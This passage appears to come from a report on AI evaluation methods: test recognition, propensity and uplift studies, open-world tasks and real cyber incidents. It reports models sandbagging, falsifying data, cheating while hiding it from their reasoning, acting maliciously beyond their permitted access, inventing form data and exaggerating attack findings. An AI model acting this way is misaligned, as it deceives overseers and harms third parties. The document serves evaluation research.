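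This is strong evidence that the sandbox contained more information than its builders realised. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary tests, because AISI had instructed the agent to investigate. An agent given a different task, such as breaking into a server, may never look for clues. Removing every clue may not help, because a real office computer has years of old files on it and, as AISI notes, an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

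### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Apollo Research did this when it tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. Such remarks appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model released between the two.

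These rates don't transfer from one set of tests to another. For the earlier launch of GPT-5.6, the news site Forkast reported that Apollo had found voiced awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The 43% is far above the 27.7% in Astra's system card, so the version, the settings or the environments must have made a large difference.

A fall from 43% to 16% also has more than one possible explanation. Leaving aside mistakes by whoever or whatever reads the reasoning, the measured rate is a product:

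$$P(\text{voiced}) = P(\text{recognised}) \times P(\text{voiced} \mid \text{recognised})$$

A model that recognises 60% of tests and writes this down in 70% of those cases would score 42%. One that recognises 80% of tests but writes this down in only 20% of those cases would score 16%, even though it is better at recognising tests.

Models sometimes suspect a test during real work, so the rate at which they voice test awareness in an evaluation needs a baseline from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. Astra voiced test awareness in 9.6% of these turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When a judge model saw Astra's new version next to the original and had to pick the real one, it chose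 Astra's 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose it 50% of the time, so the simulation was good but still distinguishable.

### Effects on propensity

Test recognition is most obviously a problem when the test measures what a model chooses to do. If a model behaves well because it expects to be checked, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves at other times. A model that behaves badly because it takes the scenario to be fake may be more careful when the consequences are real.

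In *Propensity Inference*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's surroundings affect its choices. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of each environment independently, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's aims and whether anyone would review its actions. In all, they collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

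If $p$ is the chance of unsanctioned behaviour, the analysis assumes that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $b$ is a starting level for each model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is what feature $i$ adds. The quantity $p/(1-p)$ is the *odds*. According to the institute's summary, AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, stating a goal or adding a conflict each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. That would turn a rate of 10% into about 14%. Telling a model not to take actions that people would disapprove of, or to consult them when unsure, also had large effects.

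Because the researchers assigned the features at random, this is good evidence that the features changed behaviour in these environments, but it does not show how often such behaviour happens elsewhere. The first versions of the tests typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the team revised them until it appeared. Revising tests this way can make an irrelevant feature appear to matter. If an evaluator keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, some of that result is luck. Misbehaviour will then probably fall when the evaluator removes the threat, even if the threat had no effect. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by revising the tests on random combinations of features, but they say it remains unclear how well the results generalise to more natural settings.

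The study also looked at how often the three Claude 4.5 models voiced awareness of being tested, which they did more than the other models the researchers could check. Conflicts and threats, often discussed at length in the scenarios, at most doubled the odds of awareness. Adding irrelevant material, which might make a scenario more lifelike, had modest effects on only two of the three models. The study didn't vary awareness, so it can't show how much awareness changes a model's behaviour.

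OpenAI's simulation comes closer to answering that. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73, though these counts are small. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, although awareness that neither model wrote down still could.

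Apollo was more cautious about its own results. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and thought Astra showed so much evaluation awareness that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. That seems right for the absolute rate. The difference between the models is too large to be chance, but Astra could have behaved better, been better at recognising the test, or both.

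### Effects on capability

Recognition matters less in most capability tests. An agent that has to find a flag in a practice network can easily tell that it is in an exercise, and the evaluator has asked it to do its best. Recognition lowers the score only if the agent then refuses or holds back.

There is some evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests, or sandbag. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having its capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. Apollo Research also found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced the model's deceptive behaviour. The result shows that sandbagging is possible when a scenario supplies a motive, but gives little idea of how often it lowers scores in an ordinary hacking test. Experiments with models trained to underperform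 don't establish that frequency either. AISI found no overt sandbagging when it searched its past records.

Recognising the test could even raise an agent's score. An agent that knows it is in a hacking exercise can reasonably assume that a solution exists and that someone put it within reach, which gives it a reason to persist that an intruder in a real network lacks. In its reasoning on the ExploitGym problems, Astra often considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. No experiment here measures how much this kind of knowledge affects scores.

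The evidence that cheating distorts capability scores is much firmer. CAISI found false successes in its own logs, and METR's estimate for one model changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted such successes.

### Remedies and their limits

Clear rules can prevent a lot of cheating. In one of AISI's simulations, Astra worked on difficult hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When its instructions did not mention the internet, it took malicious action against outside targets, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. The clearer wording is better for a capability test, but it changes what a propensity test measures, because many real users will give vague instructions. METR also thinks the wording of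 its prompts and tasks can influence cheating rates.

Evaluators can also remove opportunities to cheat. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and agreeing on what agents may use in each benchmark, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. A reference solution also helps by showing that the task can be solved, since AISI's most alarming case began with an impossible task. But designers can close only the loopholes they think of, and a more capable agent may find others.

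Transcript review can catch some of the cheating that other measures miss. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. It has also released software for this work, including Transect, which lets evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

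Reading transcripts can clear a model of suspected misbehaviour as well as confirm it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in one scenario the Claude 4.5 models almost never disobeyed a user unless goals conflicted. When the models did fail to send the email the user wanted, the transcripts showed that they had often stopped to ask for clarification, which may be innocent.

Automated monitors can check thousands of runs, but their error rates are hard to establish. AISI estimated how much its monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. If the monitor missed a fifth of those cases, a measured cheating rate of 12.6% would imply a true rate of nearly 16%, assuming no false alarms. That correction would be too small if both people and the monitor miss some kinds of cheating.

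Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also an incomplete record. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cheating cases, and that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87%.

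Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its Codex tasks. This is more promising than adding extra emails to an invented scenario. But it only works for situations that have already occurred, and no developer has a collection of real attacks on hospitals to use. Realism also matters for the safety of people outside the test. AISI could not tell how much Astra's attacks depended on its frequent suspicion that the environment was simulated, and other models had mistaken live systems for simulations in earlier incidents.

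GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which METR regards as mildly good news because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. Transcripts that show no misconduct could therefore come from a better-behaved model or from one whose misconduct nobody caught. METR thinks telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

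## Randomised trials of people using AI

The hospital gang consists of three people, but so far the evaluator has tested only the agent. When people use AI to cause harm, the outcome depends on them as well as on the model. They may misunderstand its advice, miss its mistakes, or give up. They can also do things that the model can't, such as handling equipment. A red team that stands in for attackers can show what skilled users might get out of a model, but not how much the model would help these three. Evaluators measure that with an *uplift trial*, which compares people who have AI with similar people who don't.

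### How an uplift trial works

For the hospital task, an evaluator could recruit 100 IT workers with no security training and randomly split them into two groups of 50. Both groups would get the same test network, time limit and internet access, but only one could use the new model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in skill or motivation. If 5 people succeeded without the model and 15 succeeded with it, the success rates would be 10% and 30%, an *uplift ratio* of 3.

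The comparison group needs the resources that people would ordinarily have. If the evaluator took away that group's search engine, the measured benefit of the model would include information that anyone can look up. As in tests of agents, participants also have to carry out the task, not just describe how they would do it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus.

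All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. One group of 77 people could use the internet and any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and filters on their devices and the network blocked AI tools. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

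The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the analysis included everyone. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. These 22 comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than the count suggests.

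Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes the possibility that AI made people slightly less likely to succeed.

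The estimate is for one task, and small gains could compound over several, as they do over the steps of a long attack. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the same statistical model estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, again with a wide interval.

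### What low completion rates can hide

A trial's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of those with it to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Only five people in the comparison group succeeded, so luck with one or two participants could have changed the result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise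 from 6.6% to 12%.

The uplift ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence that these models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success could do.

### Much larger gains on written tests

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found much greater uplift with models of the same generation. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems, and AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives (2.63 to 6.87) is for the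 odds ratio. The accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.5.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22%. The novices were still not getting everything they could from the models. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model scored 49% by itself. By early 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on the virology test without human help, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

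The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Only ten people, none with a science background, took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without AI. Only 47 people with technical backgrounds, who did the longer coding tasks, were randomly assigned. The gaps on most of the tests are so large that their direction is probably right, but ten people are too few to show how much AI would help novices in general.

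A written test also removes much of what makes laboratory work difficult for a novice, because an expert has already worked out what to ask and phrased it in the correct technical terms. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong, describe it to the model and judge whether the answer made sense. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

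### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Why the novices failed matters because better models could fix bad advice more easily than a lack of practical skill. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, which develops biosecurity tests, reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the five tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the findings in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026.

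The task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The notebooks showed that 31 of the 60 people who requested materials based their final attempt on a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) completed the task. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because, according to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, yet only 12 completed the task. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials.

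If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better at the practical work. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the trial's result to a lack of hands-on skill alone.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond much better to poorly written questions, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to how much current models would help a novice. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the size of the change is unknown. Such trials are almost bound to lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the trial's last session, and OpenAI released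 GPT-5 while the trial was still running.

### When AI slowed down experienced programmers

Impressive test results also failed to predict how useful AI would be in a trial of software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR experiment with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, so the same people worked under both conditions. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

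The developers expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

Several things probably contributed. The developers already knew their projects well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Standard benchmarks leave out much of this because they mostly use self-contained tasks that a program can score.

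Becker and colleagues warn against generalising their result to people who work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, who might well be faster with AI. The same caution applies to misuse. A novice breaking into a hospital doesn't have five years of experience with its systems, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how much AI would help the gang. The result is more relevant to skilled attackers who already know their target.

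METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The following February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4% for 47 new ones. The intervals around both estimates extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks developers probably benefit more from AI than they did in early 2025, but it considers the new data very weak evidence of how much more.

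The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI does not speed up, the trial will find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants worked on other things while an agent was running, so it was hard to measure how long a task had taken.

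Asking people how much AI helps them would avoid these problems, but their answers may be badly wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The first trial's participants were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about that result.

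Uplift trials for dangerous capabilities could face the same difficulty. As AI becomes part of ordinary search and office software, a comparison group without it becomes harder to recruit and less representative of how people would otherwise work. To measure what a new model adds, evaluators may need to let the comparison group use older models.

### How a trial can differ from an attack

A determined attacker may become better at using AI than trial participants are. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But on the one task with enough successes to analyse, heavier users did no better than lighter ones. Practice could still help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. An agent that works alone would make the user's skill less important.

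Effort and time are harder to judge. The laboratory participants earned an hourly wage with a bonus for finishing, and attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so they were not careless. But they had only four hours a day, and the rules forbade them to study the subject at home. An attacker could spend a year on the work or recruit someone with training. More time would also help people without AI, so it could widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

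The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because it supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one process. Both groups' success rates are therefore probably higher than a lone novice could achieve outside the trial, even if the AI group's results understate what better models could add.

Hong and colleagues turned safeguards off, which suits an estimate of the most help a model could give, but a trial of the released product should keep them on. Zhang and colleagues kept them on, and 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is worrying, although some participants may have received less useful answers because of refusals they never mentioned.

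### A proposed standard

Earlier uplift studies are hard to compare because their designs differ so much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, AI raised scores on biological research tasks by a factor of 1.15, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's study of bioweapons planning found an uplift ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the model's release, but a later study found a ratio of 1.5 for the same model. Many of the entries don't state the number of participants.

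Vaccaro and colleagues propose a common design with three conditions: people with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether people added anything or just passed on the model's answers. The main result would be the uplift ratio, $U$, calculated from whichever performance measure suits the task.

If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, $U$ is infinite. Under the proposal, this counts as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, the warning could easily be false. At the 6.6% success rate of Hong and colleagues' comparison group, a group of eight would have no successes 58% of the time, and a single success with AI would then make the ratio infinite. The ratio also does not show absolute risk, because $U$ is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% as for one from 10% to 50%.

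The statistical rules are more useful. A trial should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If it finds no significant difference, the researchers should also test whether the effect lies within limits they chose in advance. Hong and colleagues' main result would pass such a test with an upper limit of five, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth detecting, but would fail with an upper limit of two. The choice of limit could therefore determine whether a developer can call a model safe.

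Researchers would also have to show that a proxy task predicts results on other, similar tasks. In the paper's worked example, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target is sufficient. This is a very low threshold, because uplift on the proxy would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target.

To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running trials with people only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would be much cheaper, but it works only if benchmark scores and uplift have a stable relationship, which researchers would need many comparable trials to establish. The biology results so far are discouraging. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial to complete the core sequence, about five times the share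 that did.

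## Evidence from live tasks and deployed agents

Uplift trials involve real people, but researchers still choose the task and supply the materials. After release, a model works for users its developer doesn't know, on services that nobody has prepared for it. Researchers can study how much this difference matters by giving an agent a real task on live services, or by observing agents that others have already deployed.

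### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, use the term *open-world evaluation* for a long, messy, realistic task that evaluators judge by studying a few runs closely. They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

- *Openness:* whether the agent works with live users, services or platforms
- *Complexity and duration:* whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many interdependent steps
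- *Number of tasks:* whether there are few enough to inspect each one closely
- *Human intervention:* whether people may help with obstacles that are incidental to the ability under test
- *Method of evaluation:* whether evaluators rely mainly on the agent's logs instead of a single overall score.

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. For example, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Kapoor and colleagues count this as an open-world evaluation, although it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task with some human intervention and a qualitative assessment.

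Some researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate what agents can do. If a task is precise enough to score automatically, a developer can train a model on similar tasks, and the model may get better at the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Test questions also leak into training data, and benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work.

Benchmarks can also understate ability. Anthropic's compiler cost about $20,000, which is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so benchmark tasks have to be shorter and cheaper. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, and people can't step in to help on hundreds of tasks. An average score also shows little about the best an agent can do under favourable conditions. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure that best case because an ability that appears only under those conditions may soon become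 widespread.

Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on the threat model. A member of the hospital gang could solve a CAPTCHA in seconds, so an evaluator who solves it for the agent removes an artificial failure. An agent trying to copy itself onto rented servers might have no human to help it. For that threat, passing the CAPTCHA is part of the task, and an evaluator who solves it will overstate the danger.

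### Publishing an app

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the steps around it, such as obtaining signing certificates, posting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac, an email account, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub and an Apple developer account. Setting up the environment took the researchers about eight hours, and they did two dry runs without submitting anything. They told the agent that they were evaluating it, partly because they reasoned that a capable agent might work this out anyway and that success would demonstrate the ability whether or not the agent knew.

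The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers had to step in five times, but they attribute four to Apple's policies or infrastructure faults. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent lost track of where it had stored the developer account's credentials, asked for help, and then found a key that let it continue.

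The experiment cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, while 97.5% of the total went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through the wait, the agent began delegating these checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter notes, although nobody had told it to save money. Its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

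Someone flooding the App Store with spam would probably pay closer to $25 per app than $1,000, because an ordinary script could check the review status for almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, in case agents began submitting apps on a large scale.

When filling in Apple's form, the agent invented a phone number from a range reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help with the missing credentials. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. The final result did not show that the number was invented, and the researchers noticed only when they reviewed the logs later.

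Apple approved the app despite the false number, a sound switch that did nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors. A live service can therefore have lower standards than a well-designed test. The approval shows that the agent could get through the review, but not that it could make a good app.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A single success shows that a task is possible but gives little evidence of how reliably the agent could do it. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The researchers also did not see how the agent would respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections.

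Repeating the experiment might not settle this, because live services change and a later agent might find a description of the first run online. A few runs also aren't enough to rank models, since luck may affect the results more than differences between the models do.

The human contribution is also hard to separate from the agent's. One of the five interventions followed a crash in OpenClaw. Kapoor and colleagues classified the crash as an infrastructure fault, but they say this was a judgement call. Counting it against the agent would raise the number of avoidable interventions from one to two. The stricter count seems right for a threat in which the agent has to run unattended.

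### Competent engineering, poor research

Researchers who have spent months on a question can judge an agent's answer much more closely than Apple's reviewers, who checked whether an app met the store's rules. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. They then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agents' work. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

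One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data on which a model's predictions are based. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional money for computing and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both, giving the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was very hard to follow.

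The agents started with ideas much like the original authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the work on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer in the set-up never recommended accepting a draft, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying a different approach.

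A larger budget probably would not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Unlike a hacking agent testing an exploit, they had no easy way to check whether a research finding was valuable.

The experiment is therefore evidence that these agents could not have taken over AI research from people in mid-2026. But it is much less reassuring about hacking, where good engineering and clear feedback may be enough to succeed.

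The evidence is thin even for research. There were only five runs. Two were pilots, and another, a check on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in much the same ways. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. People also helped a little by fixing a fault in OpenClaw, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues have published the reviews so that other experts can check them, and they plan to test newer models.

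### The tools that deployed agents have

In both experiments, researchers chose the agent's affordances. Once a model is available to the public, thousands of other people choose them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of AISI and the University of Oxford, collected and studied 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software.

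Stein sorted the tools into three types. *Perception* tools let an agent read data, *reasoning* tools help it analyse data, and *action* tools let it change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. They made up only 36% of published tools, so users downloaded them disproportionately often.

*General-purpose* tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, were also unusually popular, making up 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads. An evaluator who gives an agent only a few narrow tools therefore leaves out a kind of tool that many deployed agents have. Most of the action tools were for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but some could make payments or trade cryptocurrency.

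New affordances often come from people unconnected with the model's developer. Somebody published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its own product and eight months before OpenAI did. AI systems also help to make the tools. In February 2026, 62% of new MCP servers, the programs that supply the tools, showed signs of AI assistance, compared with 6% in January 2025. Some of this rise could be due to more coding assistants labelling their work, because the study detects only assistance that leaves a visible label or trace.

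These figures measure access better than use. A download shows that someone installed a tool, but not that an agent ever called it, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download data. He suggests that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. A language model sorted the tools, and human reviewers agreed with 81% of its labels for perception, reasoning and action, and 72% of those for general or narrow purpose.

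Having a tool also doesn't mean that an agent can use it freely. Stein cites a survey of organisations using agents, in which 68% restricted them tightly, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervened. A test that lets an agent work alone for 40 hours will therefore overstate what a typical office agent could do. It better represents an agent run by an attacker, who has no reason to set such a limit.

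### Finding flaws in Firefox

Anthropic's search for flaws in the web browser Firefox began as an attempt to build a harder test, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the company noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 could do nearly all the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. For the harder test, it first gave Opus 4.6 old versions of Firefox with known flaws. The model reproduced a high percentage of the flaws, but it might have read about some of them in training.

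Anthropic then asked the model to find unreported flaws in the current version, which removed that doubt. After 20 minutes, the model reported a serious memory error, and three Anthropic researchers confirmed it. Over two weeks, the company scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

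Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found, by asking it to use them to read and write a file on the target computer. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, it succeeded with two flaws. These exploits worked only because Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox that limits the damage a hostile web page can do. The work is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model can find flaws, but much weaker evidence that it can attack people who use Firefox.

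Mozilla then built its own system for the same purpose. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview identified 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release, and that Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Some of the bugs Mozilla found with AI had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with about 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

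Mozilla rates a bug by how the browser fails, generally without checking whether anyone could exploit it, so the 271 bugs do not amount to 271 ways to break into someone's computer. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection, and some of the reports assume that the attacker has already broken through one of them.

People also did much of the work. More than 100 contributed code, and others built the system, sorted the reports and tested the fixes. An attacker could skip most of this, because they need only one set of bugs that work together and don't have to fix anything. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The gain seems to have been in speed and quantity rather than a new kind of skill.

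Outsiders can check much of this evidence. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla itself announced the fixes from the first collaboration. Mozilla also took the unusual step of publishing 12 of the later bug reports early, although it admits its selection was somewhat arbitrary. Outsiders can't easily establish how often the models failed. Kapoor and colleagues treat work of this kind as an open-world evaluation only when somebody has systematically and publicly documented the agent's role.

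### An espionage campaign

Evidence from real attacks is much harder to check. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at a handful of them.

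The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, and connected it through MCP to standard security tools, most of them freely available. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, collected logins and sorted through stolen data. In one example, it spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and a human operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

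Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it calculated this figure. The human share may have mattered more than its size suggests, because people designed the framework, chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They also decided whether to use stolen logins and which data to take.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained logins that did not work. Such a claim scores zero in a test with a hidden flag, but here the attackers had to check every result. Anthropic thought this need for checking remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models may invent less, but the 2025 report can't show whether they do.

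The success rate is difficult to interpret. According to a commentary for SC Media, a handful of 30 targets is roughly 10–17%, which could mean that the targets' defences worked or that the AI-driven approach had serious limitations. The rate also cannot be compared with one from a cyber range, because Anthropic does not state how many attempts the group made on each target or how well each was protected.

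The campaign still suggests that tests of agents working alone can be falsely reassuring. No model finished either of AISI's simulated networks before April 2026, but this group had broken into real organisations seven months earlier. It had people to make the important decisions and 30 targets to choose from, and it may have needed fewer than the 32 steps in The Last Ones. However, it is unclear how much Claude helped, because there was no comparison group and a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations without it.

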